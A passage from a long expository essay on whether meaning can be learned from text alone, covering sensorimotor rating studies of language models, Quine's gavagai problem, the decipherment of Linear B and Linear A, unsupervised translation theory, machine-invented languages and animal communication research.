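GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on senses and actions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on actions may be poor because people write less about how they move than about what they see, or because understanding a movement depends more on having made it. In *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, by Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, Anna Ivanova similarly reports that models in her tests did surprisingly well on social concepts but consistently worse on physical and spatial ones.

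These ratings measure something specific, though. Someone can know how people kick a ball and still be unsure whether "ball" deserves a 3 or a 4 for foot action. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found that a little training on the ratings makes a large difference. They further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on another 1,572. They compared which words were alike in the model's ratings with which were alike in people's. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

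Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for the senses to 0.58 on the English words. It also improved the match for actions, from 0.11 to 0.35, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. Additional training in a question-and-answer format helped much less.

The model gained no new senses from this. The ratings gave it information from human experience, so the final score doesn't measure what ordinary text conveys. But ratings of 2,358 words can't describe the feel and smell of things whose names weren't among them, so the model must already have known much of this and been unable to express it on the scale. The low scores that Xu and colleagues found therefore probably exaggerate what text leaves out.

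### Did images make the difference?

Text-only models could be missing things that pictures would easily supply. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much as the text in the largest training sets. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) proposes comparing text-only models with models that also have grounding. If the two do not measurably differ, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the question at hand.

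At first sight, adding images to a model's training makes a big difference. In Xu, Peng and colleagues' *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an early version of the same study, GPT-3.5's ratings of how visual things are had a correlation of 0.27 with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.76 for GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text. For ratings of how easy things are to imagine, the correlation was 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-4 improved most on the features most closely related to sight. In the 2025 version, how closely a feature was related to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

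But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI hasn't published. Images would explain why the gains were largest for visual features, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate this effect. Other results count against the explanation:

- In the six-senses study by Marjieh and colleagues, GPT-4 improved on the other models' average by 0.15 for colour, but also by 0.16 for pitch and 0.16 for taste. They credit better training on text.
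- *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4 matched people better than the newer GPT-4o, which OpenAI built to handle images and sound.
- GPT-4o-mini also accepts images. Before its additional training, Wu and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.08 for its visual ratings, lower than the text-only GPT-3.5 had scored on a different selection of words.
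- Xu and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as support for their conclusions, but DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model. If it equals GPT-4 on the visual features too, then images weren't necessary for GPT-4's gains.

Researchers disagree about which models count as text-only. Hauptman and colleagues describe the GPT-4 they tested as trained exclusively on text, and treat its answers as evidence of what language conveys. Xu and colleagues treat GPT-4 as a model that has also learned from images. If Xu and colleagues are right, GPT-4's guesses about fairy tale books may come partly from pictures of them. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) avoids the problem by going back to simple word embeddings.

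A fair test would train two copies of a network on the same text and show pictures to only one. None of these studies does that, nor does Cheng and Cotterell's test with missing pronouns.

A model that has learned from images may not rely on them. Xie and Alanwar gave six models text and pictures that contradicted each other. An ideal observer would rely on whichever was more reliable and adjust when the reliability changed. The models adjusted in the right direction, but only by 11% to 82% of the ideal amount, and many of their answers copied the text.

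Sight is also the only sense for which researchers have made this kind of comparison on a large scale. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, suggest using models of sound and smell to find out what each sense adds. They also point out that if language already contains a lot of sensory information, it becomes hard to tell linguistic knowledge from sensory knowledge.

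### Knowing about red and having seen it

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. Jackson argued that when she first sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Philosophers still disagree about what exactly she learns. But she could already have given a lecture on red, so it would be odd to say she hadn't known what the word referred to.

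No written test could detect what Mary lacked. Trott argues in *Language models and the ineffable* that this is a general problem for experiments on text-only models. Researchers have to put the question and the answer into words, and a model might learn from text anything that can be put into words. For example, "throbbing", "pulsing" and "beating" all describe pain that comes and goes in a rhythm, and doctors use such words to help find its cause. A model could learn to use them as well as a doctor does without ever having been in pain.

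Most positions in the debate don't require someone to have seen red to mean something by the word. For an externalist, a blind person's "red" refers to red because other people use it for red things. On the short-arm version of conceptual role theory, inferences are enough for meaning, and blind people can draw most of the inferences involving "red". The long-arm version also includes responses to red things, but a machine with a camera could respond to them without experiencing colour. Bender and Koller require a connection to what speakers use words for, which blind people have through everyday conversation.

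Harnad demands more, but he requires direct experience for only some words. A person born blind can learn "red" indirectly, from words they have connected to the world through touch and hearing, but a text-only model has no such words to start from.

Locke thought that people had to see colours to understand words for them. A strong version of the theory of embodied simulation implies something similar. It holds that people understand a word by partly reactivating the experiences that go with it, so that "bell" brings back how bells look, feel and sound. Trott explains that there is good evidence that this reactivation happens, but much less that comprehension depends on it. The research with blind people makes the strong version hard to accept. Blind people reason about colours, agree with sighted people about which ones are alike, and can explain why a children's book would have many of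 them.

If a text-only model can't know what "red" means because it has never seen red, then neither can people born blind. The objection that the model has never sensed anything at all doesn't apply to them, because they have other senses.

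## Whether an unknown language can be translated from its texts alone

People born blind learn about colour from speakers who share their language, but someone facing an unknown language wouldn't understand explanations given in it. The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought that even a linguist who lived among the speakers could never show that one translation was the only correct one.

### A linguist and a rabbit

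In Quine's example, from *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist visits a people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then tests the translation by saying "Gavagai?" as various animals appear and noting when speakers agree. But they would agree on exactly the same occasions if the word meant "attached rabbit parts" or "a stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

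The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first need to know which local expression means "is the same as". If the expression they use means "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker would answer yes whether gavagai means "rabbit" or "attached rabbit part". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say and still disagree, and that there would be no fact about which was right.

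The problem resembles the permutation argument, but the linguist has much better evidence than a reader of texts. Lewis's preference for natural kinds favours whole rabbits, and young children usually take a new noun to name a whole object, so the linguist has some reason to expect the same of the speakers. The rival translations are also very close, since a hunter who asked for attached rabbit parts would still get a rabbit. Someone with only the texts might not know whether "gavagai" had to do with rabbits, taxes or the weather.

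### How scholars read lost scripts

Scholars who decipher ancient scripts have no speakers to question. The Rosetta Stone carries the same decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts. Scholars could read the Greek, so they knew roughly what the Egyptian meant, and royal names such as Ptolemy helped them work out the sounds of some hieroglyphs. Adkins (2026), in *Cracking the code*, argues that every successful decipherment has needed outside help, usually from a bilingual text or a known related language.

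Linear B, a script on Bronze Age clay tablets from Crete and mainland Greece, has no known bilingual text. Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, began by studying patterns in its signs, most of which stand for syllables. She found words that recurred with slightly different endings, which suggested that the language inflected its words as Latin does.

Such patterns can reveal which signs share a sound. Suppose someone wrote the Italian words "amico" and "amica", for a male and a female friend, with one sign per syllable. A reader who knew no Italian would see two words that differed only in their last sign. They might guess that the signs for "co" and "ca" shared a consonant but had different vowels, without knowing what those sounds were. Kober's work led to a grid with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel, and the English architect Michael Ventris extended it.

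To turn the grid into sounds, Ventris needed a few values from elsewhere, and the University of Cambridge describes how he got them. One sign appeared so often at the start of words that it was probably a plain vowel, perhaps "a". Another resembled the sign for "ni" in a Cypriot script that scholars could already read. Some words that often appeared in headings might be place names, so he looked for Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos, which would be a-mi-ni-so in syllables. A word with "a" first and "ni" third suggested values for the other two signs. He also found Knossos itself, spelled ko-no-so. The American broadcaster PRI (2013) adds that Ventris wondered whether Kober's groups of related words worked like "Brooklyn" and "Brooklynite".

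Any of these guesses could have been wrong, but the grid made a wrong guess easier to detect. Palaima (2020) quotes a 1958 account, according to which every assumed value sets off a "chain reaction" among the signs in the same row and column. A mistake about one consonant would therefore produce wrong readings of many other words. Instead, Ventris began to find Greek words, although he had expected a language related to Etruscan.

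In *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, Judson describes the radio broadcast of 1 July 1952 in which Michael Ventris announced that the language of Linear B was Greek. Ventris had found words for shepherds, potters and bronzesmiths, and lists of wheels made of elm and willow. He then had sound values for only about two-thirds of the signs. Almost seventy years later, nearly one-sixth were still uncertain or unknown, many because so few examples survive.

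The best confirmation came from a tablet that Ventris hadn't used, which had small drawings of vessels beside the words. The word next to three-legged cauldrons, read with his sound values, was ti-ri-po-de, very close to the Greek for "tripods". He had worked out which signs were related from patterns in the texts, but he got the first sounds from place names and another script, and most of the meanings from Greek. The linguist Svenja Bonmann told the German broadcaster DW that a decipherer can do without a bilingual text, but needs some continuity with known history, such as the names of places, rulers or gods.

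### Linear A

Linear A is the older Cretan script from which Linear B developed. The two share about 60 syllable signs, so scholars can sound out much of Linear A by using the sounds those signs have in Linear B. But they don't know the language, so they are like someone reading Hungarian aloud without understanding it.

Researchers have still worked out a few words of Linear A. On one tablet, the word KU-RO comes at the end of a list whose entries add up to six, so it probably means something like "total". Woods and Jemelka, two amateurs who use chatbots as research assistants, treat sums like this as fixed points for interpreting the texts. The Aarhus University page on the Linear A specialist Ester Salgarella also mentions recognisable names of people and places, and terms for animals, food and vessels.

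KU-RO, "total", is a case of getting a word's meaning from a text in an unknown language. It is unusually easy because the meaning of "total" is mostly its conceptual role, and anyone can check it by adding up the numbers. The same method wouldn't reveal a word for "olive" unless the tablet had a picture of one.

The main obstacle is the small amount of text. Adkins says that all the surviving Linear A is about 7,500 characters, so almost any theory will have scattered matches. Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* quotes Elizabeth Barber, who described in 1974 how to calculate how much text a provable decipherment requires. Barber says there still isn't enough Linear A if its language is unrelated to any we know.

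In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, announced that he had deciphered Linear A. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), by an acquaintance of his, reports that he started with a verb that appears in prayers from five sanctuaries. He gave one unread sign the value "na", which let him connect the verb to a Semitic root meaning "to dwell". He then proposed values for 40 signs and translations of 408 words, and concluded that the language was an early relative of Hebrew. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write software that searched the inscriptions, but the guess about the root was his own. The scholar Cyrus Gordon had argued for a Semitic reading in 1957.

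Experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim when Di Mino announced it. In December 2026, Leman Altuntaş still described Linear A as undeciphered in the archaeology news site Arkeonews. A list of 408 translations is very ambitious for such a small body of text, because most of the words can't appear often enough to test their translations in many contexts.

Altuntaş's article is about the Phaistos Disk, another Cretan puzzle, which shows how easily a good fit can arise. The disk has 45 different signs. Brent Davis, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, gave 15 of them the sounds of similar-looking signs in Linear A, and chose sounds for the other 30 by how they combined. Of the 115 different pairs of neighbouring signs on the disk, 108 (94%) then matched pairs in Linear A. But Davis had chosen the sounds to make the match as close as possible, and he doesn't call the result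 a decipherment. His 2018 comparison of sign patterns is better evidence that the disk and Linear A record the same language or closely related ones, though even if he is right, nobody can read either.

AI has helped more with languages that people already know. The Long Now Foundation reports that a model called Ithaca filled gaps in damaged Athenian decrees with 62% accuracy. Experts reached 25% working alone and 72% using Ithaca. In 2019 researchers at MIT and Google used machine learning to decipher Linear B again, but Mind Matters (2019) points out that this didn't give them a way to decipher Linear A, because no one knows which language it records.

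Adkins concludes that no amount of computing can make up for a missing anchor. With enough Minoan text, a model might become fluent in Minoan and still be unable to translate it. This conclusion is fair for a corpus of 7,500 characters, but it is too strong as a general rule, because computers have learned to translate between some languages without a dictionary or any parallel text.

### Lining up two languages without a dictionary

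Unsupervised translation starts with a large collection of text in each language. Software builds embeddings for each language separately, placing words that are used in similar ways close together. Suppose a tiny English system puts "sun" at (5, 0), "moon" at (3, 1) and "bread" at (0, 2), while a German one puts "Sonne" at (0, 5), "Mond" at (−1, 3) and "Brot" at (−2, 0). A quarter-turn anticlockwise, which changes (x, y) into (−y, x), moves each English word exactly onto its German translation.

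Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and never match exactly. If researchers have a small dictionary, they can choose the rotation W that minimises

‖WX − Y‖²

where X contains the embeddings of the English words and Y those of their German translations. According to *Unsupervised Language Translation*, a set of notes on the subject, Mikolov and colleagues noticed in 2013 that embeddings have similar structures in different languages, and used about 5,000 known word pairs to line them up.

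Later researchers did without the word pairs. In one method, a program learns to rotate the English embeddings while a second program learns to distinguish them from the German ones. Training continues until the second program is little more accurate than chance. Software then pairs English and German words that are each other's nearest neighbours, and uses these pairs as a rough dictionary to calculate a better rotation.

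This produces a word list. To learn to translate sentences, the system translates a real German sentence into English, badly at first, and then trains to recover the original German from that English. This method, called back-translation, needs no human translations because the original sentence serves as the correct answer. The system does the same with real English sentences, and as it improves in one direction, it produces better practice material for the other. It also learns what fluent text looks like by repairing sentences with missing or misplaced words.

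Back-translation can't catch every mistake. If the system always turned "Sonne" into "moon" and "moon" back into "Sonne", it would recover every German sentence perfectly. The swap can still be detected because "the moon rose at six and woke the farmer" is a less likely English sentence than the same one with "sun". So the method depends on speakers of both languages using words for the same thing in similar ways. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* reported on the first two papers on translating whole sentences this way, without a dictionary or parallel text.

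### When the method fails

The similarity is often too weak. In 2018, Søgaard, who cites unsupervised translation in support of his argument about the radio, studied its limits with Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić. They found that a leading method for matching words worked well for English and Spanish but almost completely failed for English and Finnish. It also did much worse when the two collections of text were about different subjects, or when different algorithms had produced the embeddings. Using words spelled identically in both languages made the method more reliable, but those words amount to a small set of ready-made matches.

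In 2020 Yunsu Kim, Miguel Graça and Hermann Ney tested complete translation systems on ten tasks. Unsupervised systems translated much worse when the two languages were very different or when their texts covered different subjects. In every comparison, systems trained with 50,000 translated sentences did better than the best unsupervised one. Unsupervised translation therefore works best for similar languages with plenty of text about the same subjects, which is also where people need it least.

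Chatbots translate much better than these early systems, but they are poor evidence of what a model can learn from separate texts. In *Translation in the Wild*, Balashov (2025) asks how language models learn to translate when nobody trains them for it. One likely source is the translations scattered through their training text. These make up a very small share of it, but in trillions of words that can still be a lot of parallel text. When researchers removed such passages from a model's training data, the model had only a slight ability to translate.

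A 2025 paper by Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues, *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, applied a similar idea to the embeddings of whole passages. Different models give the same passage completely different numbers. The researchers trained a network to convert one model's embeddings into another's without any passage that had been embedded by both. As in word matching, one part of the system was trained to distinguish converted embeddings from real ones. The system also had to preserve the distances between passages and recover the original embedding after converting it to the other model's form and back.

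It often produced numbers close to those the second model would have given the same passage. Someone who stole only the embeddings of private emails could use this to learn some of what the emails said. The result also helps with a problem in the work of Grindrod and colleagues, who needed matching spellings to compare word meanings in two models, because here the structure alone was enough to match them.

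But the models had learned from similar collections of human writing, mostly in English, so the researchers were converting between two descriptions of much the same material, which is far easier than translating Minoan.

### A theory of translation without parallel text

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) study translation when the two sets of texts needn't be about the same subjects. They had whale calls in mind, but the theory covers anything that people can write as text.

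In the theory, a translator is a function f that turns each source text x into a text f(x) in the target language, and never gives two source texts the same translation. The learner chooses a translator f_θ from a set of candidates Θ, one of which, f⋆, is assumed to be correct. Goldwasser and colleagues picture f⋆ as a mermaid who is fluent in both languages. If English has no word for something, the mermaid might write "(something about echolocation)". A translator's error rate, err(θ), is the probability that it translates a random source text differently from the mermaid.

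The learner can't consult the mermaid. It has m source texts, x₁ to x_m, and a prior, ρ, which assigns each possible English translation a probability according to how plausible it is. A language model can provide one. GPT-3, for example, considered "The calf nursed from its mother" over 1,000 times as likely as the same sentence with "father". The learner picks the translator whose translations are most plausible overall, which means the one with the smallest value of

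Σᵢ log(1 / ρ(f_θ(xᵢ)))

A wrong translation can be plausible on its own but implausible in context. Suppose a translator renders "I just got back from the reef" as "I just returned from the ocean basin". GPT-3 gave about the same probability to passages opening with either sentence. But once the next sentence mentioned sea turtles at the reef, the correct version was about 10,000 times as likely as the wrong one. When the second "reef" was also changed to "basin", the correct version was still about 1,000 times as likely, presumably because turtles don't gather deep in the ocean. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a wrong translator will sooner or later fail to keep its text plausible, trapped in what they call a "web of deceit".

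### Welsh sharks and English sharks

Their simplest example has four English sentences: "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea", which are tiny shrimp-like animals. The learner also has three Welsh sentences:

- *bwytaodd siarc siarc*
- *bwytaodd eog bennog*
- *bwytaodd siarc eog*

"Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence and "eat" in every English one, so they probably match. Only one sentence in each language repeats an animal, so "siarc" should be "shark". The only other animal that appears with sharks in English is salmon, so "eog" should be "salmon", which leaves "herring" for "bennog". There are 24 ways to match the three Welsh animal words with different English ones, and only this one makes every Welsh sentence agree with an English sentence. This match also shows that Welsh puts the verb first.

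Suppose the Welsh collection lacked the sentence about sharks eating sharks. The two remaining sentences would describe a chain in which a siarc eats an eog and an eog eats a bennog. That fits shark, salmon and herring, but it fits salmon, herring and mysidacea just as well. A million more copies of the same two sentences wouldn't help the learner choose between these translations.

### The error bound

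Goldwasser and colleagues turn this example into a general model. Each language describes things and the links between them, such as which animal eats which, and a random process decides which links exist. With at least 99% probability, the translator that the learner picks, θ̂, satisfies

err(θ̂) ≤ O( log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m) )

The symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of things in the target language, here English.
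- r is the number of things in the source language, all of which are also among the n.
- d is the average number of links per thing, a rough measure of how rich the language is.
- α, the common ground, measures how far the two languages agree about which links exist. At 1 they agree completely about the things they share, and as α approaches 0 their links become unrelated.
- m is the number of source texts.
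- O(…) means "at most some constant times" the expression in brackets.

The second term halves when the learner has four times as many texts, and it disappears with unlimited text. The first term doesn't contain m, so more text doesn't reduce it. It covers ambiguities like the one in the shortened Welsh collection, where two different translations fit all the text in the language.

A richer language has fewer such ambiguities. If the texts link salmon only to one thing they eat and one thing that eats them, many other animals could fit the same pattern, but if they link salmon to fifty things, probably none could, which is why d is in the denominator. Because α is squared, halving the common ground quadruples the first term, and the language needs four times as many links per thing to offset this. So people could translate a rich language even if they and its speakers agreed about little.

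The full theorem has p × r where the formula has d. Here p is the chance that any given link exists, so p × r is the average number of links per thing in the source language. A rich English therefore can't make up for a source language that describes only a handful of things.

The hidden constant is also large. In one of the paper's simulations, the source language had 9 things and English had 10, with about 5 links each. For that case, the full theorem's upper limit on the error rate is more than 100, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. By the same formula, if each link had a one-in-two chance of existing, guaranteeing at most 10% errors would take about 56,000 things, even with complete agreement and unlimited text. The theorem shows what makes translation easier, but a decipherer can't use it to work out how much text to collect.

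Random links also make the problem easier than it would be for many real words, because two things in a random network rarely have the same pattern of links. "Elm" and "beech" have very similar patterns, since both are tall trees that lose their leaves and provide timber, so a translator who confused them would seldom write anything implausible.

### Languages with no known structure

In the shark example, a sentence's translation depends on the translations of its parts. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider a language without that structure. In that case, the learner relies on what nobody would say. For example, neither Welsh nor English speakers are likely to say "I died 3 times tomorrow", so the learner can reject a candidate translator that turns many real messages into such nonsense.

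In this model α is the share of possible texts that the laws of nature rule out in both languages, and T is the set of source texts before that nonsense is removed. The bound is

err(θ̂) ≤ O( log |Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|)) )

where |Θ| is the number of candidate translators and |T| the number of texts in T. Log |Θ| is roughly the length of the instructions needed to specify one translator. Translation works if those instructions are short compared with the language, and again more text eventually stops helping, once m passes |T|. Goldwasser and colleagues think this is realistic because a translator can be much simpler than a speaker. It doesn't have to know that calves nurse from their mothers in order to translate a sentence that says so.

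The researchers tested both models on artificial languages. For the first model, they varied the common ground and the value of r, and ran each simulation twenty times. Languages that described more things were easier to translate accurately. For the second model, they used a language of 100,000 texts and varied the share of nonsense. The results agreed with the theory, but the researchers had generated the languages from the same assumptions, so the tests check the mathematics but provide little evidence about real languages. The theorems also don't account for computing time. Matching 9 things to 10 gives more than 3.6 million candidate translators, and searching them all soon becomes impossible as the numbers grow.

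### How anyone would know

A translator of an unknown language might produce millions of fluent, consistent English sentences. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a good sign, but they also imagine two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a partial check on a translator's output. The translator works through a long message piece by piece, and a language model then tries to tell the original order of the translated pieces from a shuffled one. If the translator invented its output without regard to the source, the original order should make no more sense than any other, and the model should choose correctly about half the time, a score of 0.5. A higher score means the translations have captured some connection between the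 pieces. A perfect translator could also score 0.5 if the source consisted of unrelated remarks.

The check can expose a translator that makes everything up, but it is worse at catching consistent errors. If someone translated every "shark" in a story as "wolf" and every "salmon" as "deer", the result might still make sense in only one order and so pass the check.

### Languages invented by machines

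With artificial agents, researchers can test translators on unfamiliar languages while keeping some record of what the messages were about. *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2017) used pictures in place of parallel text. An agent with English captions and an agent with Japanese ones played a game in which one described a picture and the other had to find it among several. The two had learned from different pictures, with no translated captions, but they learned to translate by connecting both languages to pictures. In a simpler version with 500 words and six European languages, the first translation they offered was right 56% of the time, compared with 53% for the best method that only compared pictures.

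*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to translate a language that artificial agents had invented. A sender saw a photograph and sent a message of six symbols from a set of 64. A receiver used the message to pick the photograph out of ten. The symbols meant nothing at first, and training rewarded both agents when the receiver chose correctly. Levy and colleagues then trained a system to translate the messages into English, without giving it any messages paired with English sentences. They trained it first on ordinary English, then on the messages, and finally on back-translation and repairing damaged sentences.

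They compared each translation with five captions that people had written for the same photograph, and used only the closest one. BLEU, a standard measure, scores the overlap in words and phrases from 0 to 100.

| The nine wrong photographs | Receiver chose correctly | BLEU score of translations |
|---|---|---|
| Same category, such as other giraffes | 71% | 7.4 |
| Same broad group, such as other animals | 77% | 6.1 |
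| Chosen at random | 80% | 6.9 |
| Each from a different category | 78% | 9.2 |
| Agents sending random messages | 14% | 0.07 |

These scores are low compared with those of good systems for well-studied languages, which often score above 30, but they are far above the score for random messages. The translations usually mentioned the photograph's main object or theme, though they got many details wrong. Some of the overlap may come from phrases that suit many photographs, such as "a man standing".

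The translation system learned from English captions for the same collection of photographs that the agents had been describing, so both sets of texts were about the same giraffes and tennis matches. In Goldwasser and colleagues' terms, the common ground was close to the maximum. The experiment shows that a system can find some correspondences between two languages without being given any, but a lost language wouldn't come with English descriptions of everything its speakers had seen.

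One result seems to conflict with the theory. The agents that had to tell animals from other animals used the widest range of symbols and the least predictable messages, and their language was the hardest to translate. Levy and colleagues suggest that this kind of variety makes translation harder. But in the theory, translation is easier when a language describes many links between things, and a language can be unpredictable without doing that. Each message here had only six symbols and was about one photograph, so it could describe few links.

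### A message in Alienese

*cubefox's Shortform* (cubefox, 2024) poses the hardest version of the problem as a thought experiment. Astronomers receive a radio signal from a distant star containing about as much text as GPT-4 was trained on, all in an unknown language called Alienese. Engineers train a single language model on this text and on English. They then give the model a document presented as a set of accurate translations into English, which ends with a passage of Alienese and the word "English:", and let the model continue it.

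The example uses an alien language so that the model can't learn from existing translations. English and Chinese wouldn't provide a clean test, because any collection of text large enough to train a good model contains bilingual documents, dictionaries and translations into third languages. The Alienese text certainly contains no English, so if the model translated it correctly, it could only have done so from the structure of the two languages.

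Readers of the post disagreed about whether it could. One argued that any advanced civilisation would know about hydrogen and the same mathematics, so a learner could start there and work up to molecules, living things and fruit. Because arithmetic is the same everywhere, this would give the learner anchors like KU-RO. Cubefox asked whether the model could still work out that some string of symbols meant "fruit" if neither collection contained any advanced mathematics or physics. Another reader said it would depend on how much the aliens' subjects overlapped with ours, and that removing the most likely overlaps would obviously make success less likely.

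A third reader compared the task to breaking a code. If someone replaces each letter of an English message with a fixed symbol, the frequencies of the symbols soon reveal the letters. Replacing whole words is harder to undo, but word frequencies and which words appear together still help. The clues are weaker still between two languages, and the reader doubted that a model trained only to predict text would exploit them well. This is a good objection to cubefox's prompt. Predicting the next word of Alienese and the next word of English never requires a model to match the two languages, whereas unsupervised translation systems are at least trained to do so. A fluent but invented translation would also continue the document as smoothly as a correct one.

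The same reader also worried that some words could be swapped while nearly all the associations between them stayed intact. Goldwasser and colleagues' first term limits such swaps. Text on the scale of GPT-4's training data would probably describe so many links that few swaps would be possible, if humans and aliens agree on enough of the links. But nobody knows α for a species that might have no eyes, parents or money, and we can't learn it from the Alienese text. Goldwasser and colleagues' theory also assumes that one of the candidate translations is correct, but the mermaid might be able to give only a vague gloss, "(something about…)", for every line.

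If the match succeeded, an English speaker would learn a great deal about the aliens, such as that some creature eats some fruit, because they already know what eating and fruit are. The text-only model would have found which Alienese words behave like which English ones, but that alone wouldn't give it any connection to fruit that it didn't already have. Searle could do the same calculations by hand in his room for Welsh and Alienese, and produce excellent translations of both, without knowing that any of the sentences were about sharks.

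## Whether animal signals can be translated by finding patterns in them

Biologists can watch the whales that Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind, unlike the senders of Alienese, and note which animal called, what was happening at the time and what the others did next. Nearly everything known about the meaning of animal calls comes from such observations and from experiments. Some researchers now hope that software can get much further by finding patterns in recordings, as language models do with text.

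### How biologists find out what a call means

Vervet monkeys in East Africa give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys on the ground run into the trees when they hear the leopard call. They look up or hide in bushes at the eagle call, and stand on their hind legs and look around in the grass at the snake call.

These observations don't prove that the monkeys get information from the calls, since the listeners may have seen the leopard for themselves. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler tested this in Kenya and published the results in 1980. They played recordings of the calls from a hidden loudspeaker when no predator was around. The monkeys tended to respond as if the predator that matched the call were there. Changing the length and loudness of the recordings made little difference, so the monkeys weren't just reacting to how frightened the caller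 sounded.

Biologists call this a playback experiment, and it is still the standard test. In *Using machine learning to decode animal communication*, Rutz, Bronstein and colleagues (2023) are optimistic about what AI can add. But there is no Rosetta Stone for animals, as the University of St Andrews explains in *The code breakers*, its account of their article, so the meanings still have to come from observation and experiment.

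Playback still faces Quine's "gavagai" problem. The leopard call could mean "leopard", "danger on the ground" or "run up a tree", and the monkeys would run up a tree in each case. Further experiments can narrow the choice. Vervets' "wrr" and "chutter" calls sound different, but both are about neighbouring groups. Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played one monkey's wrr when no other group was near, until her companions stopped paying attention. They then ignored her chutter too. When the researchers did the same with leopard and eagle alarms, monkeys who had learned to ignore one still responded to the other. So vervets seem to treat calls as alike when they are about the same thing, even if they sound different.

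That still doesn't show which English word best translates the leopard call. There may be no best translation, because a monkey that always responds to leopards by climbing doesn't need separate calls meaning "leopard" and "climb".

The honeybee's waggle dance can be translated more exactly. A bee that has found food runs in a straight line on the honeycomb while waggling her body. The angle between her run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and the run lasts longer when the food is further away. The Austrian biologist Karl von Frisch worked this out by putting food in known places and watching which way the bees danced. Researchers later built a mechanical bee whose dances sent real bees in directions the researchers chose.

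Someone who had only a film of the honeycomb might partly decode the bees' dance. The dance's angle for a given patch of flowers shifts by about 15 degrees an hour on average as the sun moves across the sky, and a viewer who knew the time of day might guess why. But the viewer would need to know about the sun, and would need to see where the bees went to find out that the dance was about food.

### Animals that learned human signs

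Some researchers have taught animals human signs. The best-known ape in this research was Kanzi, a bonobo who died in 2025. He communicated with lexigrams, abstract symbols on a keyboard that stand for words, and reportedly mastered several hundred. According to Fondation Pierre du Bois' *"AI" for Deciphering Animal Communication* (2026), he began by silently watching trainers teach the symbols to his mother. He had picked up many of them before anyone tried to teach him.

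Kanzi also understood a good deal of spoken English. In a 1993 study, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave him 660 requests, many too odd for him to have learned by habit. He carried out about 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl.

Alex, a grey parrot, learned to name objects, colours and shapes in English. His trainer, the psychologist Irene Pepperberg, had two people demonstrate each word in front of him. One held up an object and asked what it was, and the other got to keep it for a while if they answered correctly. Alex could then compete for the object himself. His reward for saying "key" was a key, which made the link between the word and the object unusually clear.

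Kanzi learned his symbols among people who used them while sharing food and playing with him, and Alex could see and hold what each word referred to. Neither animal worked out human language from recordings. Their success is evidence that an animal can learn words through shared activity, which the octopus on the cable lacked, but not that anyone could learn them without it.

Such results can be misleading, as the case of a horse named Clever Hans showed. In Berlin in the early 1900s, Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. People watching Hans tensed slightly as he approached the right number and relaxed when he reached it, and he had learned to stop tapping when they relaxed. In most of Kanzi's trials, the person giving the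 request stayed out of his sight to prevent this sort of cueing.

Software can make a similar mistake. If researchers record every distress call in one room and every contentment call in another, a program may learn to recognise the rooms by their echoes. It would score well on more recordings made the same way without having learned anything about distress.

### What researchers have found in sperm whale codas

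Sperm whales exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. The biologist Shane Gero has spent nearly twenty years recording two clans in the Caribbean and noting what the whales were doing when they made each sound. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Could Finally Let Us Talk with Animals*, he found that whales seem to use particular codas to identify one another, and that young whales learn codas by repeating the adults around them. This evidence about meaning came from knowing which whales were calling and whom they were with.

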